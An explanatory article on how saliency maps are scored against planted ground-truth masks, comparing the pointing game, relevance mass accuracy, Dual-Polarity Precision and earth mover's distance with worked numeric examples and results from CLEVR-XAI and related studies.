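# Localization metrics for scoring saliency maps against planted ground-truth masks

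## Saliency maps, planted masks and what a score assumes

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, one per pixel of an image, that represent how much each pixel mattered to a model's output. Researchers also call it an attribution map, or a heatmap because they usually show the numbers as a coloured overlay on the image. An attribution method computes the map from a trained model and an input, and the value it gives a pixel is that pixel's relevance. A hospital with a network that finds cancers in X-rays might use such a map to learn whether the network relies on the tissue or on a timestamp in the corner of the image.

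A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) observes that there are as many unknowns as input values but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit the same output. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the model used, so nobody can check whether the map is right. Localization metrics avoid this problem by using images in which an experimenter has planted a signal in a known region. The metric scores how well the map agrees with that region.

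### Ten attribution methods

Ten methods are common in experiments of this kind. In the table, f is the model's score for the class or answer being explained, x_i is one input value and R_i is its relevance.

| Method | How it computes relevance |
|---|---|
| Gradient | R_i = ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the score changes with a tiny change in the input value |
| Gradient×Input | R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, the same rate multiplied by the input value |
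| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise |
| Integrated Gradients | The average gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (often black) to the real one, times the difference between the two |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, except that the backward pass through each ReLU unit also discards negative values |
| LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) | The output score, handed back layer by layer in proportion to what each neuron contributed |
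| Excitation Backprop | LRP with a rule that counts only positive contributions, in every layer |
| Grad-CAM | A sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients, cut off below zero and enlarged to image size |
| LIME | The weights of a simple linear model, fitted to the outputs that result from hiding random sets of image patches |
| XRAI | Integrated Gradients added up over segments of the image, with the segments then ranked |

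The maps differ considerably in resolution. Gradient gives a separate value to each colour channel of each pixel, and the experimenter must combine these into one value per pixel before scoring. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value. Grad-CAM starts from a very coarse grid, typically 7×7 or 14×14 for a 224×224-pixel image (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, 2026), and enlarging it to the size of the image spreads each cell over hundreds of pixels.

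### Planting a signal

A planted signal is an image feature that the experimenter inserts or renders, so that its position is known and the label or answer depends on it. The pixels it occupies form the ground-truth mask, G. The mask contains |G| pixels, and its area fraction is p = |G|/N, where N is the number of pixels in the image.

Making the image usually produces the mask as well. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) alter photographs of birds with a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue, and count every pixel that changed as part of what they call the effective region. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and paste them into scenes from another, so the outline of the cut-out is the mask. Domeniconi and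 colleagues draw circles, squares and triangles over crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books.

Even when the signal is planted, somebody has to decide where it ends. A model that recognises a shape by its edges uses the pixels just outside the shape as well as just inside it. The software package that *XAI-Units* (2025) describes therefore adds a contour to the mask, three pixels wide by default.

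### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, apply the idea to questions about rendered scenes. They started from the image generator of CLEVR, an older visual reasoning dataset, and produced 10,000 new images. Each shows 3 to 10 geometric objects placed at random on a plain grey surface. The objects vary in shape (three options), colour (eight), material (two) and size (two), and are often close together or partly hidden by one another.

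The generator stores a scene graph for every image, which records each object's attributes, location and relations to the other objects. To find which pixels belong to each object, Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object. Each question also has a program, a sequence of operations such as "keep the cyan objects". Running the program on the scene graph gives the correct answer and identifies the objects it depends on, so nobody has to choose those objects or draw their masks by hand.

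A viewer can answer each of the 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", by examining one object. Each question has two masks, one covering only the target object and the other covering every object in the scene. The second mask provides a weak check, because the grey background carries no information and any relevance assigned to it is a mistake.

The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparison and spatial relations, with programs of up to 24 operations. Arras and colleagues concede that the relevant objects have no unique definition for these questions, so they offer four nested masks. In one example, the program singles out a small brown sphere by its material and shape, then selects the other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask (Unique) covers only the sphere. The next (Unique First-non-empty) adds the three other small objects. The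 third (Union) adds a large purple cylinder, which the program selected at an early step only because it is shiny like the sphere. The last mask covers every object in the scene.

| Questions | Mask | Mean size in pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Single Object | 428 | 2.6% |
| Simple | All Objects | 2,654 | 16.2% |
| Complex | Unique | 837 | 5.1% |
| Complex | Unique First-non-empty | 1,042 | 6.4% |
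| Complex | Union | 1,958 | 12.0% |
| Complex | All Objects | 2,650 | 16.2% |

These sizes are for 128×128-pixel images, the model's input size. Sizes vary widely around the averages, from 40 to 2,040 pixels for a single target object.

The model is a Relation Network that Arras and colleagues trained on the original CLEVR training set. A small convolutional network turns the image into feature maps, and a recurrent network encodes the question. Further layers process every pair of image positions together with the question, then select one of 28 possible answers. The model answers 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. Arras and colleagues score maps only for the correct answers.

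Questions have an advantage over plain classification for testing saliency maps because two questions about the same image call for different objects. A method that highlights whatever is conspicuous will do badly on at least one of them. The images also come from the same distribution as the training data, unlike the images in tests that delete pixels and measure how far the prediction falls.

### What a score takes for granted

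Any score against a planted mask assumes that the model uses only the masked region and that a good map puts its relevance there.

Scoring a saliency map against a planted mask assumes that the model uses the planted signal, which planting alone does not guarantee. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth: the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. A planted mask records the first, but a saliency map is supposed to show the second. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects baseball bats from the presence of a hitter and a glove. A correct map for that model would highlight the hitter and the glove, so it would score poorly against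 a mask drawn around the bat.

In a dataset of dogs and birds by Adebayo and colleagues, the background predicted the label perfectly, and they mistakenly concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it reached high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone and from both together. Since either cue is sufficient, the background's perfect correlation with the label does not show which cue the model uses.

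Their own remedy is to make the competing cue unreliable. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant the signal according to the new label. A model that ignores the signal then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. Any model that does clearly better must be using the signal. In their main image experiment, with r = 0.5, 70% of the trained models passed 95% accuracy, and they scored saliency maps only from those models.

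Yang and Kim test the trained model directly. Their object classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%, chance level for ten classes, when they removed the pasted objects, but did not fall at all when they replaced the scene with grey. Kim and colleagues test every combination of a letter and two boxes on a black background and confirm that the prediction changes only when the intended object does. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) does something similar with real X-rays on which experts have marked findings. It edits the marked region and keeps only the images where the edit shows that this region drives the prediction.

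Domeniconi and colleagues argue more indirectly. All six of their shape classes share one distribution of backgrounds, so the background cannot predict the class, and their models still reach around 99% accuracy on test images. They therefore "reasonably assume" that the model's decision regions match the mask. This seems right about the background, but it does not show which pixels of the shape the model needs.

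A model can also use the absence of a signal. Suppose positive images carry a watermark at the top edge and negative images carry one at the bottom. The model may predict "negative" because the top edge is empty, in which case relevance there is correct even though it lies outside the watermark. Zhou and colleagues account for this by using a mask that covers every region where any version of the signal could have appeared. This works for signals with fixed locations, but if an object could appear anywhere, the mask would approach the whole image and no longer be useful.

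For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues support the first assumption with questions about colour. A model might infer an object's shape from its surroundings, but the colour appears only on the object itself, so a good map for these questions should highlight only that object. The researchers repeated the tuning and scoring on colour questions alone. If the model had been using other parts of the image to answer the other questions, the scores should have risen markedly. For the three best methods, they rose by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Arras and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the target object for every type of question.

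This is decent evidence, but it uses the attribution methods to validate the masks that are then used to rank those same methods. A method that favoured the target object for reasons unrelated to the model would also score steadily across question types. The weaker methods were less steady, too. On the mass score, for instance, Guided Backprop rose from 0.58 to 0.64 and SmoothGrad fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Deleting the target object and checking whether the answer changed, as Yang and Kim did with their pasted objects, would have tested the model without relying on the maps. The masks also leave out shadows, which can help identify a shape, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge.

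The mask must also fit the task. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) reuses the CLEVR-XAI scenes to train a classifier that decides which material, metal or rubber, dominates a scene. No single object determines the answer, so the paper uses the mask that covers all objects. A single-object mask would have penalized a good map for correctly highlighting the other objects.

### When the model uses only part of the object

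The second assumption is harmless if it means only that most of the relevance should fall inside the mask. It becomes doubtful when a metric requires the relevance to fill the mask. A few pixels are enough to tell that a sphere is cyan, and a corner may be enough to tell a cube from a cylinder. Arras and colleagues make this objection to scores that compare the map's outline with the object's, since a trained classifier might rely on only part of the object's surface. A map that showed this faithfully would leave much of the mask empty, and such a score would count the empty part as an error of the method.

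A low score can therefore result from the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the saliency method. The clearest example in CLEVR-XAI is a question about the colour of a yellow rubber ball, which the model answered with "brown". The maps pointed to a small brown cylinder nearby, and every method in the comparison scored 0.0 against the ball. Arras and colleagues read this as the model picking the wrong object, in which case the maps correctly showed the object it used, which the mask did not cover. They therefore exclude wrong answers. When they kept only the correct answers to which the model gave a probability above 0.99999, scores generally rose, with no change to the methods. They suggest that a less certain model may spread its relevance over several objects.

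Kim and colleagues point out that evaluations that merely assume the model reasons in a certain way confound the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. One way to reduce this confounding is to replace the binary mask with measured weights. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark of synthetic birds, remove one part S_j of the object at a time, such as a wing, and take the change in the output, g_j = f(x) − f(x without S_j), as that part's true importance. A part that the model ignores then gets a weight near zero even though it belongs to the object. Most localization metrics treat all pixels of the mask alike, so a difference between two methods on the same model and images is easier to interpret than either score alone.

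### Three small maps for checking the arithmetic

The metrics are easier to compare on an example small enough to score by hand. The example here is an image of 100 pixels, 10 of which contain the planted signal, so N = 100, |G| = 10 and p = 0.1. Three invented maps, A, B and C, each assign one relevance value, zero or positive, to every pixel.

| Map | The 10 pixels in the mask | The 90 pixels outside |
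|---|---|---|
| A | one at 10, nine at 0 | nine at 1, 81 at 0 |
| B | ten at 4 | one at 5, twenty at 3, 69 at 0 |
| C | six at 5, four at 0 | two at 4, 88 at 0.5 |

Map A has a single strong spike on the signal and sparse, weak relevance elsewhere. Map B covers the signal evenly but spills over onto a region twice the signal's size, and its highest value lies outside the mask. Map C covers a little more than half of the signal and assigns weak relevance to nearly everything else. The table omits the pixels' positions in the image because scores that add, count or rank relevance values do not depend on them.

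## The pointing game

The pointing game ignores everything in a saliency map except its highest pixel. If that pixel lies in the mask, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, devised it to test whether a map can pick out one kind of object in a crowded photograph. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take an image and a class of object that appears in it. The class comes from the image's annotation, so the model does not have to predict it.
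2. Compute the saliency map for that class.
3. Find the pixel with the highest relevance.
4. Count a hit if the pixel lies on any annotated object of that class, and a miss if it does not.
5. For each class, divide the hits by the hits plus the misses.
6. Average the results over all classes.

An image with a dog and a bicycle therefore yields two maps and two results. Averaging over classes gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. If a method scores 90 hits out of 100 for dogs and 2 out of 10 for bicycles, its accuracy is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, even though it hit 92 times out of 110, or 84%. With planted signals, the mask G replaces the annotation. If there is only one kind of signal, averaging over classes is unnecessary.

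Of the three small maps, A hits because its single value of 10 lies in the mask. B misses because its highest value, 5, lies outside the mask. C hits because all six pixels that tie for the highest value are in the mask.

### Reasons for looking at one pixel

Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that does not require a map to cover the whole object. This suits planted signals, since a map that highlights only the part of the object that the model uses still scores a hit. They also wanted to keep the model's classification accuracy out of the score, so the annotation supplies the class.

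Their other reason was that the game needs very little post-processing, so it can compare different kinds of map more fairly. It needs no threshold, and multiplying a whole map by a constant doesn't change the result. For example, they tried to sharpen several methods by subtracting a map of the evidence against the class from the map of the evidence for it. For CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, the second map is just the negative of the first, so the subtraction doubled every value and CAM's accuracy stayed at 61.9%.

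But a hit reveals little about the rest of the map. Map A hits even though it gives nine of the ten signal pixels no relevance and puts 47% of its total relevance outside the mask. Map B covers the entire signal and misses. In practice, the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which uses the subtraction just described, had the best pointing accuracy on all three networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. But when they used the maps to draw a box around the main object in an image, it failed 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. They explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object.

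### The 15-pixel margin

Zhang and colleagues expand every annotated region by 15 pixels before they check for a hit. They did this to be fair to CAM, whose maps were only 7 pixels along the shorter side. The images were 224 pixels along that side, so each map pixel spans 32 image pixels, and the margin is about half that. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) kept the margin in *There and Back Again*, where they count a hit if the highest pixel lies within 15 pixels of the object.

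For a large object in a photograph, the margin is a modest allowance. A square of 150×150 pixels grows from 22,500 pixels to 32,400, an increase of 44%. A small planted signal is another matter. A 20×20 square has 400 pixels, and the same square with a 15-pixel margin on every side measures 50×50 and has 2,500, more than six times as many. (If the margin is a straight-line distance, the corners are round and the total is about 2,250.)

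In a 224×224 image, the margin raises the target's share of the image from 0.8% to 5.0%. In a 128×128 image, the size that CLEVR-XAI uses, the share rises from 2.4% to 15.3%. The average target object in CLEVR-XAI's simple questions is slightly larger than the square without its margin, and the enlarged target would be almost as big as all the objects in an average scene combined. A map that peaks on a neighbouring object could then easily score a hit.

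The margin seems hard to justify for planted signals, because the mask is exact and the test is whether a method finds it. A study that includes very coarse maps could report accuracy with and without the margin to show how much each method gains from it.

### Ties and binary maps

The procedure assumes that a map has one highest pixel, but many maps have several. In a LIME map, for example, all the pixels of the top patch tie. Gu and Tresp (2020) point out in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* that SmoothGrad clips the highest values to make the picture clearer. Every clipped pixel then has the same maximum value. In a binary map, all the pixels with value 1 tie.

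When several pixels tie for the maximum, software usually picks one without reporting the tie. NumPy's `argmax`, for example, returns the first maximum in the array, which is normally the tied pixel nearest the top of the image. This is a poor rule because the result then depends on where the signal is in the image.

A more explicit rule counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the mask. This is easy to apply but rewards vague maps, since a map with the same value everywhere would always score a hit. Partial credit avoids this by scoring the share of tied pixels that lie in the mask, which is also the average result of picking one of them at random. Suppose map B is made binary by setting its 31 positive pixels to 1. Ten of them are in the mask, so the first rule gives a full hit and the second gives 10/31 = 0.32. Map C scores 1 under either rule.

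Another option is to turn a binary map into a graded one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) needed to do this in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* because their method searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the model's output, which produces a binary mask with no well-defined maximum. They add together four masks per image, covering between 2.5% and 20% of it, so a pixel that appears in all four gets a value of 4. They then blur the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels in a 224-pixel image, so the maximum tends to fall well inside the region the masks share.

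With the blur, the method hit 88.0% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007 with the VGG16 network, the best result in the comparison for that network. But this score measures the method and the blur together. Fong and colleagues also used smaller masks for COCO, another photo collection, because its objects are smaller. That is reasonable tuning, but it gives the method information about the target's size that the gradient, for instance, does not get.

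Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried choosing a point without taking a map's maximum. They covered parts of the image with blurred circles of various sizes, kept the 10% of circles that lowered the model's score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest. This method did slightly worse than taking the maximum of a map made with blurred circles of one size (42.3% against 45.4%).

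In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) replace the single point for binary maps. They object that a map tracing an object's border can score zero, just like a map of a region slightly outside the object. Their metric, the hit rate, counts a hit if more than half of the selected pixels lie on the object. The binary version of map B would miss, because 32% of its selected pixels lie on the object.

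### When one pixel decides

Even without ties, the result can depend on a single noisy value. Lowering the highest pixel of map B from 5 to 3.9 changes the map from a miss to a hit, although its other 99 pixels stay the same. Gradient maps are especially prone to this because their neighbouring pixels can have very different values.

Zhang and colleagues therefore blur the maps from three of their methods, including the gradient and LRP, before looking for the maximum. The blur's standard deviation is 2% of the image's longer side, or roughly 4 or 5 pixels in a 224×224 image. They report that it helps slightly. Blurring moves the maximum from an isolated spike to a cluster of fairly high pixels, which is probably closer to what a person would see in the map. Because "minimal post-processing" can include a blur, researchers who blur some maps should report which ones and by how much.

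Averaging over many images reduces noise that is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, but each map contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the number of images has to be fairly large. For a method with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 independent images and 1.4 points with 1,000. With 100 images, a three-point difference between two methods is little evidence that one is better.

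### Always pointing at the centre

People tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle, which makes the pointing game easier than it looks. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, and it was right 69.5% of the time on VOC 2007. Its accuracy fell to 42.6% on a subset they defined as difficult, in which objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

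Fong and Vedaldi ran the same baseline on about 20,000 COCO images. The table compares its accuracy in both studies with that of two saliency methods. Zhang and colleagues' figures are for GoogleNet.

| Images | Centre | Gradient | Contrastive Excitation Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, all (Zhang and colleagues) | 69.5% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| VOC 2007, difficult | 42.6% | 61.4% | 72.3% |
| COCO, all (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 42.6% | 53.8% |
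| COCO, difficult | 19.4% | 36.3% | 48.3% |
| COCO subset, all (Fong and Vedaldi) | 27.9% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| COCO subset, difficult | 17.9% | 28.2% | 42.0% |

An accuracy of 79.3% is only 9.8 points above the 69.5% scored by the centre baseline, which uses no information about the image. Some methods score below the baseline. LRP scored 68.1% on VOC 2007 with CNN-S, a smaller network, and Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell below the baseline at most layers of ResNet50. Grad-CAM was competitive only at the last convolutional layer, where people normally use it. The baseline's success on VOC also comes partly from the annotations, which are rectangles that include some background, whereas the COCO annotations follow the objects' outlines.

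Placing a planted signal at random removes nearly all of this advantage, because the centre is then no better a guess than most other places. A small advantage remains because a signal that must fit inside the image can cover the centre from many positions but a corner from only one. For a 20×20 square placed uniformly at random in a 128×128 image, 20 of the 109 possible positions along each axis cover the centre pixel, so the baseline hits with probability (20/109)² = 3.4%, compared with an area fraction of 2.4%. With the 15-pixel margin, 50 positions count along each axis and the baseline rises to 21%, which is another reason not to use the margin here.

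Rendered scenes need a little more care because objects spread evenly over a floor are not spread evenly over an image of it. If the signal always appears in the same place, as a watermark in one corner does, a baseline that always points there would score 100%. Such baselines take almost no compute to run because they need no model.

### The extended pointing game

Gu and Tresp were surprised by how well the centre baseline did, so they proposed a stricter version of the game. They keep just enough of the highest-relevance pixels to hold m percent of the map's total relevance, and count a hit if those pixels lie within the object's box. They repeat this for values of m from 0 to 100 and plot the results as a curve. Near 0 only the highest pixel is left, so the curve starts at the original pointing game. As m grows, more of the map's relevance must fall inside the box to count as a hit.

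The total relevance is 19 in map A, 105 in map B and 82 in map C. A's highest pixel holds 10/19 of the map's relevance, so A hits until m reaches 53%, when pixels outside the mask are included. C's six highest pixels hold 30/82, so C hits up to 37%. B never hits, because the first pixel kept is outside the mask. The curve separates A from C, which the original game could not do. However, one pixel outside the mask can still turn a hit into a miss, and at high values of m almost any map will include one.

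Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use a more forgiving version. They score each remaining pixel separately, so the accuracy for a map is the share of those pixels that lie in the box. They also call the horizontal axis "energy", but define it as the number of pixels kept divided by the number with positive relevance. Fifty percent energy therefore means half of the positive pixels, which may hold much more than half of the relevance. (The "energy-based pointing game" is different again, and is really a mass score.)

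Map B benefits most from this change. Its score starts at 0, rises to 10/11 = 0.91 once the ten signal pixels are included, and falls to 0.32 when every positive pixel counts.

| Map | Original game | Gu and Tresp: hits up to | Iwana and colleagues: all positive pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hit | 53% of relevance | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| B | Miss | Never | 10/31 = 0.32 |
| C | Hit | 37% of relevance | 6/96 = 0.06 |

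The same kind of reversal appeared in a test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Iwana and colleagues compared their own variant of LRP with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate below 67% energy and their variant was more accurate above it, so reporting only one point on the curve could have made either method look better. Puzzlingly, their random baseline stays near zero at every energy level, although the fraction of evenly scattered points that land in the box should be about equal to the box's share of the image area.

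## Scores based on attribution mass

Mass scores use the relevance of every pixel in a map. Arras and colleagues define relevance mass accuracy as the relevance inside the mask divided by the relevance in the whole image:

mass accuracy = (sum of R_i over the pixels in G) / (sum of R_i over all N pixels)

If no pixel has negative relevance, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the relevance falls in the mask. Like the pointing game, it needs no threshold and doesn't change when the map is multiplied by a constant. It is undefined for a map that contains only zeros. Grad-CAM produced such maps for some CLEVR-XAI questions, and Arras and colleagues excluded them from their analysis, so these failures don't lower its score.

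### One ratio under several names

Researchers have introduced this ratio more than once, under different names. The paper that introduced Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, calls it the energy-based pointing game. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it to compare variants of LRP and called it attribution localization. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) calls it importance mass accuracy. The versions differ only in which region counts as correct and how they treat negative relevance.

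| Metric | Region | Negative relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass accuracy | Segmentation mask | Discarded or made positive when the colour channels are combined |
| Energy-based pointing game | Bounding box | None, because Score-CAM cuts its maps off at zero |
| Attribution localization | Bounding box | Discarded |
| Importance mass accuracy | Segmentation mask | Made positive |

The Weighting Game uses the same ratio with a segmentation mask. Some studies instead report the share of relevance outside the mask, called the false positive attribution rate. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) call this share importance mass error in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It equals one minus mass accuracy.

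A bounding box is more lenient than an exact mask. For example, a circle fills only 79% of the square around it, so a box would count relevance in the four corners as correct. With a planted signal, the exact mask is known, so there is no need to use a box.

### What the ratio rewards

The three small maps give the following scores.

| Map | Relevance in the mask | Total relevance | Mass accuracy |
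|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 19 | 0.526 |
| B | 4 × 10 = 40 | 40 + 5 + 60 = 105 | 0.381 |
| C | 5 × 6 = 30 | 30 + 8 + 44 = 82 | 0.366 |

Map A ranks first although it highlights only one of the ten signal pixels. The ratio rises with the share of relevance inside the mask, whether that relevance covers the whole signal or sits on a single pixel. If the nine weak pixels outside the mask were set to zero, map A would get a perfect score.

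Mass accuracy ignores signal pixels that the map leaves unmarked, and this is partly deliberate. A model may need only part of an object, so Clark and colleagues want a score that penalizes only relevance in the wrong place. But mass accuracy does not show when a method misses most of what the model used. If the model relies on all four corners of a square and the map marks only one, the score is still 1.

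A faint background lowers map C's score by more than half. The 88 background pixels, each at 0.5, would be barely visible on a colour scale from 0 to 5, but together they hold 44 units of relevance, compared with 30 on the signal. Without them the score would be 30/38 = 0.789, and C would move from last place to first.

The effect is stronger in a real image because the background has many more pixels. If a map gives a relevance of 1 to each of the 428 pixels of an average target in CLEVR-XAI's simple questions and 0.027 to every other pixel, the two regions hold about the same total. The map then scores 0.5, although most people would call it excellent.

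A single outlier can also distort the score. Raising map B's highest pixel, which lies outside the mask, from 5 to 50 lowers the score from 0.381 to 40/150 = 0.267. An outlier inside the mask has the opposite effect. Raising map A's spike from 10 to 100 increases its score to 100/109 = 0.917, although the map highlights no more of the signal than before. For the same reason, squaring a map before scoring can change the result considerably.

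### Variation between images

Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy generally varies more from image to image than relevance rank accuracy, which measures how many of the highest-ranked pixels lie in the mask. On the simple questions, the standard deviations of mass and rank accuracy were 0.35 and 0.18 for the plain gradient, and 0.27 and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients.

They attribute this to outliers. A few extremely high values outside the mask can hold much of a map's total relevance, but they take up only a few places in the ranking. This explanation fits the differences between methods, since the gap was widest for those based on raw gradients, which tend to be noisy, and small for LRP (0.17 and 0.15). Grad-CAM showed the reverse (0.10 and 0.23), probably because its mass scores were so close to zero that they had little room to vary.

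A standard deviation of 0.35 is very large for a score between 0 and 1. Scores spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so the gradient must have scored near 0 on many images and near 1 on many others. Its average of 0.49 is therefore a poor description of a typical map. A study would also need nearly four times as many images to estimate the gradient's average mass score as precisely as its average rank score. This hardly matters with almost 40,000 questions, but it would with 100 images.

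### Maps with negative relevance

Many attribution methods, including Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, can give a pixel negative relevance, which usually means the pixel counts against the answer. Such values cannot go directly into the mass ratio because positive and negative relevance would cancel out in the total.

Suppose a model has to recognise a planted circle in an image that also contains a square. Two maps both place 6 units of positive relevance on the circle and 4 elsewhere. The first also places −5 on the square, which makes sense because the square is evidence for a different answer. The second instead places the −5 on the circle.

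| Treatment of negative relevance | −5 on the square | −5 on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 6/5 = 1.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Discard negative values | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Use absolute values | 6/15 = 0.40 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

If the signs are kept, the score can exceed 1, and it is undefined if the positive and negative values cancel exactly. Discarding negative values gives the two maps the same score. Using absolute values gives the higher score to the map in which the circle counts as evidence against "circle".

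Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, propose Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) to avoid this problem. They split the map into a positive part, R⁺ = max(R, 0), and a negative part, R⁻ = max(−R, 0), and score each separately:

- P_pos = (sum of R⁺ inside G) / (sum of R⁺ over all pixels + ε)
- P_neg = (sum of R⁻ outside G) / (sum of R⁻ over all pixels + ε)
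- DPP = (P_pos + P_neg) / 2

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. P_pos is ordinary mass accuracy with negative values discarded, while P_neg rewards negative relevance outside the mask. In the example, both maps have P_pos = 0.6. The map with −5 on the square has P_neg = 1 and a DPP of 0.8. The other has P_neg = 0 and a DPP of 0.3, so the more sensible map now scores much higher.

However, it makes little sense to use DPP to rank methods whose maps have negative values against methods whose maps don't. A map without negative values has P_neg = 0, so its DPP is half its mass accuracy (0.263 for map A, 0.190 for B and 0.183 for C). Such a map can score at most 0.5, which Cedro and Chlebus also give as the baseline for a signed map with randomly allocated relevance. A perfect Grad-CAM map could therefore have the same DPP as a meaningless Integrated Gradients map.

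The DPP also weights its two halves equally, however little negative relevance there is. If one pixel outside the mask in map A changed from 0 to −0.01, P_neg would jump from 0 to almost 1 (assuming ε is much smaller than 0.01) and the DPP would rise from 0.263 to about 0.763. Weighting the two halves by the amount of relevance in each would remove this jump. A simpler option is to report P_pos and P_neg separately, along with the share of relevance that is negative.

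DPP also treats negative relevance inside the mask as a mistake. This is reasonable for methods whose values represent contributions to the output, but a negative value in a plain gradient map means that making the pixel brighter would lower the output. If the planted signal is a black letter on a white page, a correct gradient map could be negative all over the letter, and DPP would penalize it.

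### How far the relevance misses

None of these ratios depends on how far misplaced relevance lies from the mask. Map B assigns a relevance of 3 to each of 20 pixels outside the mask, and its mass accuracy is 0.381 whether those pixels border the mask or are in the opposite corner of the image.

The earth mover's distance does take this into account. The name comes from the image of a pile of earth that has to be moved to fill a hole, where the cost is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. To apply it to a saliency map, the experimenter first scales the map and the mask so that each adds up to 1, which gives every pixel in the mask a value of 1/|G|. If T_ij is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and d_ij is the distance between them, then

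EMD = the smallest possible sum of T_ij · d_ij over all pairs of pixels,

where the amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its relevance in the scaled map and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in the scaled mask. Clark and colleagues measure the distance in a straight line and turn the result into a score for which higher is better:

score = 1 − EMD / δ_max

Here δ_max is the largest distance between any two pixels in the image. For a 64×64 image it is 63√2, or about 89 pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues report EMD/δ_max without subtracting it from one, so lower is better in their results. Both versions are called "EMD", so the scores are easy to misread.

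A single row of 101 pixels, numbered 0 to 100, shows the difference from mass accuracy. The signal is pixel 50, and δ_max is 100.

| Where the map puts its relevance | Mass accuracy | EMD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on pixel 51 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| All on pixel 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Evenly over the whole row | 0.01 | 25.2 | 0.75 |

Mass accuracy gives a near miss and a far miss the same score, while the distance distinguishes them. This distinction is useful for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, which may highlight the right place but spill over the edge of a small signal.

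The normalized score can also be high for a useless map. In the example, an even spread scores 0.75, and no map can score below 0.50 because no pixel is more than 50 away from the signal. If the signal were at pixel 0, a map with all its relevance on pixel 100 would score 0. The lowest possible score therefore depends on where the signal is, and a score of 0.8 means little without the score of an uninformative map on the same images.

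Unlike mass accuracy, the distance also penalizes a map for covering only part of the signal. If the signal occupied ten neighbouring pixels in the row and a map put all its relevance on the first, its mass accuracy would be 1. But the relevance would have to move 4.5 pixels on average to fill the mask, so the distance-based score would be 0.955. The penalty is small because pixels in a compact signal are close together. Clark and colleagues tested this on an 8×8 image with four invented maps, and found that a map of part of the shape scored higher than a map of its outline.

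Misplaced relevance that lands closer to the target isn't always a smaller error, though. In CLEVR-XAI, a map that highlights the object next to the target is just as wrong as one that highlights an object across the scene. What the misplaced relevance landed on can be more informative than its distance from the target, and mass accuracy can measure this if there is more than one mask. For Integrated Gradients, Arras and colleagues found on average 71% of the relevance on the target object and 97% on all objects together, so the method put about 26% on other objects and only 3% on the background. By the same calculation, the plain gradient put 34% on the background.

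### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

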